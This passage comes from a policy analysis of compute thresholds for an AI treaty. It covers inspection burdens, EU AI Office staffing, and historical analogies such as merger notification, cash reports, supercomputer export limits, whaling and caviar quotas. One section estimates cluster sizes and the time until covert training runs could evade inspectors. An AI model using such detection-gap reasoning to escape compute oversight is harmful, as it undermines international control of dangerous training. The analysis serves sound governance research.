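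MIRI also admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable" and does not suggest a larger size that would be. Scher and colleagues would locate chips by combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, electricity data, inspections and whistleblowers. These methods should work better on large clusters, but neither publication gives a detection rate for any size. How strict a workable threshold can be depends on the smallest cluster that inspectors could reliably find, and that size is still unknown.

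The next table combines the two kinds of burden. It starts with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 and applies different defaults for three years. The model counts use Kumar and Manning's medians for 2028. Counts for thresholds below 10^25 FLOP are based on the assumption that cutting the threshold a hundredfold still covers about ten times as many models.

| Default | Threshold at end of 2028 | Models above it | H100s for a 100-day run |
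|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 1.39-fold a year | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | about 120 | 7,800 |
| Frozen | 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 2,900 |
| Halves each year | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | about 460 | 360 |
| Falls threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | about 850 | 110 |
| Falls sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | outside the range of the counts | 13 |

The threefold schedule covers about five times as many models as the frozen threshold, and inspectors would have to find clusters one twenty-seventh the size. The sixfold schedule lowers the threshold until an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could exceed it in 100 days. The threefold schedule would reach that level after about four years and nine months. If 16 chips are too few to monitor reliably, either schedule should stop before reaching that level.

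### The people who would do the checking

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models under the AI Act, shows how many staff a regulator might have. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before its new powers took effect in August. The Commission gave the European Parliament a slightly higher figure for the AI safety unit, more than 40 of the office's 140 or so staff, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September New York Times article that put the unit at about 40 people and said that limited staff and budget were hindering enforcement.

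If 77 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median estimate, each of the 36 staff would have about two models to supervise. With 165 models in 2028 and no new staff, each would have between four and five. These ratios are rough. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate models unavailable in Europe, which lowers the number to supervise, but that companies modifying a large model may also have duties, which raises it.

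The EU AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*), but hiring has been slow. In 2025 the Commission was aiming for the equivalent of 202 full-time staff by the end of that year (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer for question E-001868/25*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the safety unit still had no head and the office no lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed an adviser, and on 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

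The group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This is the closest thing to a workload estimate, and it amounts to about one person for each model in Kumar and Manning's median for 2028. Even a frozen threshold would therefore require the EU to more than quadruple its evaluation team.

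Verifying compliance with a treaty would take more work per model than enforcing the EU's rules. EU officials read documents and test models, whereas Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Ownership of chips is fairly concentrated, so inspectors could cover most of the world's AI compute by dealing with a few owners. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of it at the end of 2025.

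A lower threshold adds the most work in the remaining 29% of compute, which lies outside the five companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and puts the company's share of the world's compute at 10% to 15%. These figures imply a world total equivalent to 11 to 17 million H100s, of which 3 to 5 million are in that 29%. Those chips could form at most about 170 clusters big enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, or up to 17,000 big enough for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP. The real numbers are lower, since many of the chips sit together in large data centres. Still, each tenfold cut in the threshold could multiply the number of sites to inspect by up to ten, even though it adds far fewer known models.

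Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually replace some of the visits. If the devices work, a treaty could set a lower threshold with the same number of inspectors. A schedule that depends on these devices should not start until inspectors have tested them.

Developers also bear compliance costs, which the model-count forecasts don't estimate. Any fixed cost adds proportionally more to the cost of a small run. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a monitoring rule costs a developer $1 million. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, this adds about 1.4% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run and 14% at 10^25. At 10^24, it exceeds the cost of the run itself, about $700,000. A falling monitoring threshold would therefore effectively ban many small projects unless the duties got lighter as it fell.

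### Covert projects and long pauses

The argument over whether Anthropic's disclosure makes a long pause harder to enforce was partly about Plan A, which would make new algorithms public on the assumption that inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. The commenter backslashN wondered whether unmonitored clusters had already become dangerous. Another commenter added that better algorithms seem easier to find than the planners assumed. Since Plan A would force developers to share these algorithms, a secret project would benefit too.

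Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that matching Fable 5.0 still takes about 10^26 FLOP, which would require about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, at a price of around a billion dollars. Its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more compute. Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 may need 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 430,000 H100s over the same period.

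These would be hard to hide because of their size, so the disclosure doesn't show that a small group could secretly train a leading model today. A state might be able to if the treaty's chip inventory were incomplete. One per cent of the world's AI compute is equivalent to 110,000 to 170,000 H100s, enough for about four to six simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would need a very accurate inventory to rule out even one such run.

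Nesov's reply is also about present algorithms, and a long pause has to withstand future ones. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes *D* FLOP today, that *F* is the largest run a cluster could complete without inspectors finding it, and that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year. A covert project becomes feasible after

ln(*D*/*F*) / ln *a* years.

If *D* is 10^26 FLOP, *F* is 10^24 (a cluster of 290 chips) and *a* is 3, this takes 4.2 years. It takes 6.6 years with twofold progress and 2.9 with fivefold. At threefold progress, the treaty gains 2.1 years if the capability needs ten times as much compute as assumed, or if inspectors learn to find clusters a tenth as large. Nesov is right that *D* matters, but *F* matters just as much, and inspectors can lower it.

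Under the same assumptions, a threshold frozen at 10^25 FLOP would fail sooner. After 2.1 years, developers could train a model with the dangerous capability below the threshold, openly and legally. If the threshold instead fell threefold a year and stopped at 10^24 FLOP, the smallest run that inspectors could reliably find, it would stay below the compute needed for that capability for the full 4.2 years. This would give the parties twice as long to end the deadlock, but inspectors would have to find clusters a tenth the size.

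## Natural experiments: legal thresholds that went unrevised for years

Forecasts are the only evidence of how many developers a frozen compute threshold would burden, but older laws show what happens when a threshold goes unrevised for years. Three American examples are the size of deal above which companies must report a merger, the amount of cash that banks must report, and the computer speed above which exporters needed a licence. Inflation reduced the real value of the first two and faster chips overtook the third, so all three came to cover more and more ordinary activity, as a frozen compute threshold does when chips get cheaper. The merger threshold is the most informative because Congress eventually raised it and an economist studied the mergers that no longer had to be reported.

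### Merger notification and the burden of a frozen number

Before 1976, American companies could merge first and deal with antitrust officials afterwards, and officials found it hard to undo a completed merger. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) describes one case in which a gas company bought its only potential rival and the government's challenge lasted 17 years. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before a large merger, and then to wait, usually for 30 days. Broadly, it covered deals worth at least $15 million. The Act did not change which mergers were legal.

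Its supporters expected about 150 notifications a year, according to Howell's *Why premerger review needed reform, and still does*. Companies reported 4,926 transactions in fiscal year 2000, according to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2000* (2001). Inflation was one reason the number was so much higher. US consumer prices roughly tripled between 1976 and 2000, so a deal that just reached the threshold in 2000 was worth only about $5 million in 1976 dollars.

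But most of the later growth came from a merger boom rather than inflation. Reported transactions more than tripled between 1991 and 2000, while prices rose by about a quarter. The total value of reported deals grew from less than $375 billion to about $3 trillion in seven years. AI developers' growing budgets have a similar effect on a frozen compute threshold.

Hatch (2000), in *S. 1854, the 21st Century Acquisition Reform and Improvements Act of 2000*, argued to the Senate for change. He complained that nobody had adjusted the thresholds even for inflation, that the agencies wasted effort on deals Congress had never meant them to review, and that a *second request*, a demand for more documents, often cost a company over $1 million. But the agencies made second requests in only 2.1% of transactions in fiscal 2000, and the number of investigations with one fell from 111 to 98 in a year when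 notifications reached a record. For most companies, the burden was a form, a $45,000 fee and a short wait, which the agencies ended early in 81% of cases when companies asked.

In December 2000 Congress raised the threshold to $50 million. The FTC (2001) described this and the accompanying amendments as the first significant changes to that part of the law since 1976. Congress also made the threshold rise automatically with national income from 2005, a form of looser drift. Leahy (2000) said in *Passage of S. 1854* that the antitrust agencies supported the new thresholds. For deals between $50 million and $200 million, the bill required a report only if both companies were also above a certain size, much as California's AI law combines a compute threshold with a revenue test.

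The new threshold did little more than offset inflation, since $15 million in 1976 was worth about $45 million in 2000. It still eliminated over half of the reports, based on Hatch's figure for 1999. He told the Senate that the exempted deals would not pose any competitive concerns. But according to their own records, the agencies had opened an average of 135 investigations a year into reported deals of this kind from 1994 to 2000, about a third of all their merger investigations.

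### What the higher threshold let through

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used the sudden change to test whether companies behave differently when they don't have to report. He divided about 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011 into groups. *Newly exempt* deals were large enough to need a report before 2001 but not afterwards, while *never-exempt* deals needed one throughout. He also separated *horizontal* mergers, between companies in the same industry, from all others. Horizontal mergers are more likely to reduce competition, so companies planning them have more to fear from a review.

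The averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018). They leave out 2001, when the threshold changed.

| Average per year | 1994–2000 | 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications, newly exempt deals | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations, newly exempt deals | 160 | 12 |
| Investigations, never-exempt deals | 286 | 250 |
| Mergers, newly exempt | 2,128 | 1,595 |
| Mergers, never-exempt | 1,536 | 1,271 |

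Investigations of newly exempt deals fell by more than 90%. The agencies could still challenge any of these mergers, but they rarely learned of them in time. The number of mergers fell in both groups because the boom had ended, so a simple before-and-after count would make it look as if the higher threshold had encouraged no mergers.

Wollmann dealt with this by comparing the groups in three ways at once. If *H* is the number of horizontal mergers, *N* the number of other mergers, and Δ the change from before 2001 to after, then

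effect = (Δ*H* − Δ*N*) for newly exempt deals − (Δ*H* − Δ*N*) for never-exempt deals.

The first bracket removes anything that affected all small deals alike, such as the end of the boom. Subtracting the second removes anything that made horizontal mergers more popular at every size. The remainder should be the effect of no longer having to report. A simpler test would compare deals just above and just below $50 million, but companies tend to choose round prices. The data include 293 deals at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in any of the neighbouring $100,000 bands that Wollmann checked.

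The formula gives 324 extra horizontal mergers a year. Wollmann found no clear change among deals that were never exempt. He concluded that almost all of the increase came from companies responding to the weaker scrutiny, which implies that the old rule had deterred many mergers without the agencies having to fight them. The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) puts the output of the companies involved at more than $50 billion over ten years.

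The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Excluding deals above $150 million, Wollmann estimated 235 extra horizontal mergers a year when he compared counts, and a rise of about 21% when he compared percentages. Newly exempt horizontal mergers averaged about 570 a year, so a 21% rise is closer to 100 extra mergers than to 235. The estimate from counts is higher because other mergers were more numerous and so fell by more in absolute terms when the boom ended, which makes horizontal mergers look more resilient. The $50 billion figure depends on this higher estimate.

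Stapp accepts that the threshold affected merger activity but not that the extra mergers did harm. The industry codes that Wollmann used to identify competitors are often far broader than real markets, so two companies with the same code may not compete at all. The agencies blocked only 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 after, too few to tell whether the exemption let through deals they would have stopped. Wollmann wrote that his findings didn't establish where the threshold should be, since exemptions also save companies and agencies money.

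Wollmann's later paper *How to Get Away with Merger* answers part of this objection for one industry. It studies about 4,000 changes of ownership among American kidney dialysis centres between 1996 and 2017. Patients need treatment several times a week, so a merger of two small centres can leave a town with no alternative. When a reportable purchase would have greatly reduced local competition, the FTC forced the buyer to sell centres in up to 90% of cases. For exempt purchases, it almost never did so, even when the result was a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced competition, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%.

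Wollmann estimates that requiring reports of all these purchases would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. His estimate leaves out the costs to the companies. The result may not apply to other industries, because Medicare, the public insurer, sets most dialysis prices, so dialysis companies compete on quality of care.

Companies also disclosed less once they no longer had to report. In Wollmann's data for *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, about 60% of mergers had no public price, and the number of these unpriced mergers rose by nearly 50% relative to other mergers after the change. His first study had left them out, and including them more than doubled his estimate of the output affected by exempt horizontal mergers. Raising a treaty's compute threshold would probably cause a similar loss of information, since a developer who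 no longer has to report a run has less reason to publish anything about it.

Automatic increases have since raised the merger threshold to $134 million. Some states have introduced their own notification rules, and a senator discussed lowering the federal threshold in 2019, but Congress has not lowered it and it keeps rising by default. Congress took 24 years to correct a threshold that was too low, and the first thorough evidence that the new threshold was too high came 18 years after that change.

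### The $10,000 cash report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks, casinos and some other businesses to report large cash transactions, so that investigators can trace the proceeds of crime. The Act left the threshold to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation (*Currency Transaction Reports*, 2024). The current threshold is worth less than $1,400 in 1972 money. Businesses filed about 167 million reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and the yearly number has grown by about 62% since 2002. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

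Inflation caused only part of the growth. Congress and the Treasury also extended the rule to more kinds of businesses, and since 1987 businesses have had to add together a customer's transactions on the same day. The Treasury lets banks exempt some customers, but GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) found that wider use of these exemptions could have reduced the number of reports filed in 2006, which exceeded 15 million. In GAO's later study, banks still said they found the exemptions hard to apply. If an AI treaty relies on exemptions to ease the burden of a falling threshold, some developers will probably find the procedure more trouble than it is worth.

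From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used the government's main database to open about 5.4% of the reports filed in those years. But an unopened report may still become useful if its subject later comes under suspicion. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* relays the tax investigators' case for the system, including a 98% conviction rate in cases that used filings under the Act. That rate covers other kinds of filings as well as cash reports, and it doesn't show that investigators needed the reports inflation added, which cover amounts between $10,000 and $72,880.

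The threshold was apparently still $10,000 in late 2026, although several people were trying to change it:

- Two senators introduced a bill to raise it in October 2025, as Senator Kennedy's office announced in *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025).
- A House committee text from January 2026, Loudermilk's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), would raise it to $30,000 and update it every five years.
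- In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary said his department was considering higher thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Even $30,000 would be less than half of the inflation-adjusted figure. Yet the Treasury set the threshold by regulation and could have raised it at any time in the past 54 years without a vote in Congress. A threshold can thus go unrevised for decades without a deadlock, as long as each report costs little and no one who pays for it has a strong enough reason to push for a change. GAO found in 2020 that doubling the threshold would have cut banks' cash reports by 65%, but that opinions on doing so were mixed.

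### How more reports can carry less information

Too many reports may also do harm by hiding the important ones. Takáts (2011) modeled this formally in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* for another report the same law requires, the *suspicious activity report*, which banks file when they judge that a transaction may be criminal. The government uses these reports to choose whom to investigate, and it fines banks that fail to report money laundering.

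A simplified version shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that a report costs the bank *c*, that the fine for missing a case of laundering is *F*, and that the bank puts the probability of laundering at *q*. The bank reports whenever the expected fine is greater than the cost of reporting:

*q* × *F* > *c*, or *q* > *c*/*F*.

If a report costs $50 and the fine for failing to report a criminal transaction is $5,000, the bank reports every transaction with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. If the fine rises to $5 million, the bank reports everything above 0.001%. The bank still knows which customers look most suspicious, but the government can no longer tell from whether the bank filed a report.

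Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's customers include 100 launderers and that the government can investigate 200 reports. Under the low fine, the bank files 200 reports, 60 of them on launderers, and the government catches all 60. Under the high fine, it files 20,000 reports, 95 of them on launderers. If the government can't tell the reports apart, its 200 investigations catch about one. In the extreme case, the bank reports every transaction, and the government can't tell from the reports which ones the bank finds suspicious.

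Takáts found American data consistent with his model, but heavier enforcement doesn't always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

The model fits the cash reports less well. Banks file those by rule rather than by judgement, so there is no judgement for a larger volume to dilute. Investigators also search the database for particular people instead of reading it through, so ten million extra entries don't make the useful one much harder to find. GAO's figures on unopened reports are therefore good evidence that banks wasted effort but weak evidence of crying wolf.

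The same difference matters for compute thresholds. Under a reporting threshold, extra reports could sit in a database until an official had a reason to read them. Under a monitoring threshold like the one Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors must approve each run, so every harmless run takes up a small staff's time. Severe penalties for undeclared runs can also overload inspectors, because cautious developers may declare runs well below the threshold, adding cases that the treaty's annex doesn't require.

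### Export limits on fast computers

The third threshold most resembles a compute threshold because it was based on hardware performance. In the 1990s American companies needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed, since foreign militaries could use them to design weapons. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). As processors improved, ordinary business machines passed the limit.

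In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the limits and sorted countries into four groups. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reported that the third group, tier 3, included countries that might pose a security risk, and that exporters then sent several computers to China and Russia without licences, 17 of them illegally.

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which required exporters to notify the government before sending a tier 3 country any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS and gave officials ten days to object. The president could raise that level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days, which Congress later cut to 60. The report had to cover whether such computers were available abroad, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect American security.

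The waiting period applied only to the level for advance notice. The president could still raise the licensing threshold at once, and in August 2000 he raised it to 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO. It reached 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. Measured from 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, the threshold rose 95-fold in six years, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured from 7,000, the top of the range Congress had told GAO to examine, it rose 27-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

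GAO repeatedly examined the reasons for these increases and was never satisfied with them. The administration justified the July 1999 increase by saying that computers at the old limit had become so "widely available" that their export was "uncontrollable". GAO could not assess this claim because neither the administration nor any law had defined either term. It also found that the executive branch had never clearly stated which security interests the limits were supposed to protect, according to testimony summarised in GAO's *Export Controls*.

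The January 2001 increase had a different weakness. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) notes that the president's report recognised *clustering*, in which a buyer links many slower computers to get the power of a fast one. Clustering was a good reason to doubt that limits on single machines still worked, but the president's report didn't address all the military uses of computers at the new level or their implications for national security. The Register (2001) reports that Democrats thought the controls ineffective because buyers could get such computers from other countries.

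The government next raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS because it expected servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to become widely available soon. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that GAO surveyed ten companies after the increase and found only one that had such a system. GAO called the decision "analytically weak" and apparently premature. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with a new unit, Weighted TeraFlops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the official reasons still fell short of what the 1998 act required.

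GAO's objections were mostly about missing analysis, and it didn't show that any of the higher limits had led to a particular military harm. But it identified a mistake that parties to an AI treaty could easily repeat, which is to assume that a technology becomes less dangerous as it becomes easier to buy. Once a computer is on sale everywhere, a government has reason to stop restricting it, because it can no longer keep it from a determined buyer, but the computer is still just as useful for designing weapons. Similarly, cheaper chips don't make an AI model safer.

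Clustering is also the closest parallel in these cases to algorithmic efficiency. Even if the limit had stayed frozen, it would have weakened as buyers learned to combine legal machines. It would also have covered more ordinary computers, so it would have drifted both looser and tighter, as a frozen compute threshold does.

The procedure Congress designed had mixed results. If the right limit doubled every year, a wait of 180 days would leave the old one too strict by a factor of about 1.4, a small error to accept for time to examine the reasons. An AI treaty could likewise require a delay and a written justification for every loosening, but not for a scheduled tightening. But requiring reasons didn't produce good ones. Congress could object to an increase but seldom stopped one, so the administration lost little by submitting a weak report. A treaty would need to give someone the power to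 send back an inadequate justification.

### Which error people noticed, and how fast they corrected it

| | Merger notification | Cash reports | Computer exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the drift | Inflation, then a merger boom | Inflation, and more businesses under the rule | Faster chips |
| Size of the drift | About threefold in 24 years | 7.3-fold in 51 years | 27- to 95-fold increase in the limit over six years |
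| Who paid for strictness | Merging companies and the agencies | Banks and their customers | Computer makers and licensing officials |
| Who risked harm from a higher limit | Customers in small markets | Victims of crime that investigators miss | The United States and its allies |
| Time until the threshold rose | 24 years | No rise after 54 years | Three and a half years, then about a year or less |

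The speed of correction depended more on who bore the cost than on how wrong the number was. A few computer makers stood to lose large sales, and the government changed their threshold repeatedly. Banks and their customers share the cost of cash reports in small amounts, and that threshold hasn't moved. If this pattern holds, a strict ban on AI training would bring fast, well-funded pressure from the few companies with the largest runs. A reporting threshold that had fallen too far could stay too low for decades, or never be corrected, if it mainly bothered universities and small firms with little power. That is a serious argument against tighter drift without a floor.

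People usually noticed over-inclusion first, because each unnecessary report leaves a record and someone has paid to file it. The agencies have no record of mergers that escape review, so Wollmann had to reconstruct the missing cases from a commercial database. The computer controls were a partial exception, since the unlicensed exports were discovered within about three years of the 1996 increase. They were easier to detect because exporters were still selling large physical machines and Congress had asked auditors to investigate.

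During a deadlock, then, evidence of burden will probably build up faster than evidence of missed danger, even if missed danger is the larger problem. States that want a higher threshold could cite many reports of harmless runs, while those that want a lower one would have to argue about runs nobody had inspected. A treaty could partly correct this imbalance by having inspectors examine a random sample of training runs just below the threshold every year. Without such a sample, a lack of reported harm below the threshold is poor evidence that the threshold is low enough.

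The merger case also shows that an automatic schedule can preserve an error. Congress indexed the threshold in response to complaints about burden, before anyone had measured what the exemption would let through. Later evidence suggested that the threshold should not rise, but it kept rising because stopping it would have required a new law. A schedule for lowering a compute threshold could likewise continue after the evidence stopped supporting it.

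### Where the analogy breaks down

The first two thresholds drifted far more slowly than a compute threshold would. Inflation took 51 years to cut the real value of $10,000 by a factor of 7.3. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a compute threshold would change by that factor in under two years, and it would loosen rather than tighten. Congress could leave the merger threshold alone for a generation and still fix it with one amendment, but a treaty body would have to act within a few years. Only the computer limits drifted at a comparable pace, and the government kept them current through decisions that its own auditors considered poorly reasoned.

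Inflation also makes a fixed monetary threshold cover more cases over time. If the parties considered only the thresholds for mergers and cash, they would conclude that an unrevised threshold becomes too strict and should rise by default. That conclusion fits the falling cost of reaching a compute threshold, but not the growing capability of models that stay below it.

None of these errors could have caused a catastrophe on the scale that the drafters of AI treaties fear. A faster computer may have helped a foreign weapons programme, and some dialysis patients probably died earlier than they would have. But the government could prevent further harm to patients by lowering the merger threshold tomorrow, whereas it could not recall the weights of a dangerous model. The three histories can therefore show how people notice and correct a bad threshold, but not how heavily to weigh a missed danger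 against an unnecessary report.

Finally, a single government controlled each threshold. Companies could lobby against the rules or buy their computers elsewhere, but they could not veto a revision or withdraw from American law, as a state might with a treaty.

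## Treaty histories: limits that stayed strict or lapsed when parties deadlocked

In long disputes over whales, sturgeon, krill and mackerel, states have blocked revisions and, in a few cases, left the treaty. The whaling and sturgeon rules set the limit at zero unless enough states agree on something else. The krill and mackerel fisheries had looser defaults, so when talks failed, a restriction expired or each state chose its own limit.

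| | What applies without agreement | Who has to agree | Length of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | No commercial catch | Three-quarters of the votes | Since 1990, when a promised review was due |
| Caviar from shared sturgeon stocks | No exports | Every state that shares the stock | Briefly in 2001, a year from 2006, then from about 2010 |
| Antarctic krill | An overall cap, but no limits for separate areas | Every member of the commission | Since 2024 |
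| North-east Atlantic mackerel | Whatever quota each state sets itself | Five coastal states and the EU | Since 2010 |

### Whaling: zero until three-quarters agree otherwise

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits in the Schedule, a list of rules attached to a 1946 treaty. Changing the Schedule takes a three-quarters majority, according to IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations. In 1982 members voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Under the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, limits for the 1985/86 season "and thereafter shall be zero". The same paragraph commits the IWC to a full assessment by 1990 and to considering other limits, but it has no expiry date, so the limit stays at zero until three-quarters of the votes favour another number.

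The majority needed to lift the whaling ban has never formed. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the ban "no longer necessary", *Another close call whaling moratorium* reports, but lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2024 members voted 37 to 12 for a resolution supporting the ban, according to *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), which campaigns against whaling. The voting rule also stops opponents of whaling from adding protection. In 2018 a proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary failed despite a vote of 39 to 25 in favor, IISD reports.

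Whaling states have legal ways around the ban. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections, so it did not bind them. Japan later withdrew its objection and hunted under scientific permits, which governments can issue to their own whalers. Iceland did not object, but it left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempts it from the ban.

The figures below come from the IWC's *Total catches*. They combine commercial and scientific whaling, leave out hunting by indigenous peoples, and count each Antarctic season in the year it began.

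| Whales killed | Norway | Japan | Iceland | Soviet Union and South Korea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 379 | 2,769 | 116 | 3,097 | 6,361 |
| 1990 | 5 | 327 | 0 | 0 | 332 |
| 1995 | 218 | 540 | 0 | 0 | 758 |
| 2000 | 487 | 532 | 0 | 0 | 1,019 |
| 2005 | 639 | 1,243 | 39 | 0 | 1,921 |

The whale catch fell by 95% in four years, then grew almost sixfold as three governments used their exemptions. In 2005 it was still less than a third of the 1986 figure. Norway took about 2,000 minke whales a year before the ban, according to EIA. After it resumed commercial whaling in 1993, its catch peaked at 736 in 2014, by the IWC's count. The zero limit was only part of the cause, since Norway was also under threat of sanctions when it paused its commercial hunt after 1987, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*.

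EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) credits the moratorium with preventing the extinction of several great whale species and allowing some populations to recover, but older rules deserve part of the credit. In the Southern Hemisphere, the Schedule for 1982/83 already set zero limits for fin and sei whales and classed blue and humpback whales as protected, though it still allowed whalers to take up to 7,072 minke whales. The moratorium stopped most of the minke hunting, but the recovery of the larger species began with protections that members had agreed on earlier, species by species.

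### Caviar: no exports until the exporters agree

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) regulates exports and imports but not fishing. Its *Resolution Conf. 12.7 (Rev. CoP16)* recommends that countries refuse to import caviar and meat from a sturgeon stock shared by several countries unless those countries have set export quotas by an agreed procedure. Without an agreement, they can't legally sell caviar from that stock abroad.

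Halting the caviar trade worked quickly in two early cases. CITES imposed a temporary ban in 2001 because of poaching, and the five Caspian states had to take stronger action before they got quotas for 2002 to 2005, according to Scoop's *UN-Backed Body Lowers Export Quotas For Caviar*. In January 2006 the CITES secretariat withheld new quotas until exporters gave it more information about their stocks (press release reposted by Pick-upau, 2006). Dialogue Earth's *UN relaxes ban on Caspian caviar exports* reports that a year later the five states had agreed to cut their combined catch quotas by 20% from the 2005 level, and CITES then authorised exports of nearly 96 tonnes of caviar, about 15% below the 2005 quotas. The 2006 halt was a response to missing information more than to a failed negotiation, so it is an imperfect test of a deadlock default. But the exporters were losing sales, and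 they accepted lower quotas within about a year.

The rule also gives each state a veto over exports. In 2007, Romania, Bulgaria and Ukraine wanted zero quotas for the lower Danube, while Serbia asked for a small quota for beluga, the most expensive caviar. The states did not agree, so Serbia got no quota, according to Pick-upau's *Following 2006 ban, CITES authorizes 2007 quotas for all*.

But agreement did not guarantee protection. The 2008 quotas still allowed exports even though beluga stocks had fallen by 90% in 20 years, as critics complained in *CITES caviar export quotas steady* (2008). Russia itself had proposed in March that the Caspian states stop fishing for sturgeon for five years. The only voluntary cut was to the Persian sturgeon quota, from 38,000 to 37,000 kilograms, according to Innovations Report's *New CITES quotas allow more caviar export, further jeopardize endangered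 sturgeon*. The threat of a zero quota had given exporters a reason to agree on a quota, but not on a low one. Parties to an AI treaty who faced a harsh default might also settle quickly on a bad threshold.

After that, the states stopped requesting quotas. CITES's *Export quotas for specimens of Acipenseriformes species included in Appendix II* (2010) marks entries for which the secretariat received no quota. By 2018 the range states had reported no commercial harvest or export of wild caviar from the listed shared stocks for more than eight years, and CITES was publishing zero quotas every year. The default had ended the legal trade in wild caviar from these stocks when few fish were left.

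Its effect on illegal trade is harder to judge. CITES received information that late publication of the 2003 and 2004 quotas had increased smuggling, because traders could not get legal caviar. Once the quotas were published, some traders apparently obtained fresh caviar illegally and exported it under the annual quota, so fishers took the allowed amount twice. A zero quota at least removes this cover, since any wild caviar from the stock that crosses a border is then suspect. But official reports don't count poached fish, and sturgeon mature so slowly that a decade without legal exports may be too short for them to recover.

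### Why Iceland and Japan left

People who oppose strict defaults argue that states will not stay in a treaty whose rules they can't change. The whaling case seems to support them, since Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and Japan left in 2019. Iceland and Norway also helped found a rival body for the North Atlantic, and an Icelandic delegate told its first meeting that dissatisfaction with the IWC's zero limits was one of the reasons for creating it. However, apparently no state left CITES over the sturgeon rule, which was just as strict.

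The IWC's members disagree about its purpose. The 1946 convention provides for rules on the "conservation and utilization of whale resources" (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946), but some members oppose all commercial whaling, even of healthy stocks. Japan's 2018 reform package would have set catch limits for sustainable whaling and created a committee to propose them. It would also have had members recognise that a "fundamental divergence of views" had blocked decisions on the convention's main objective. The IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that the proposed catch limits failed. Japan left the following June. The Caspian states, by contrast, all accepted that exports should depend on the condition of the stock, but disagreed about how much to allow.

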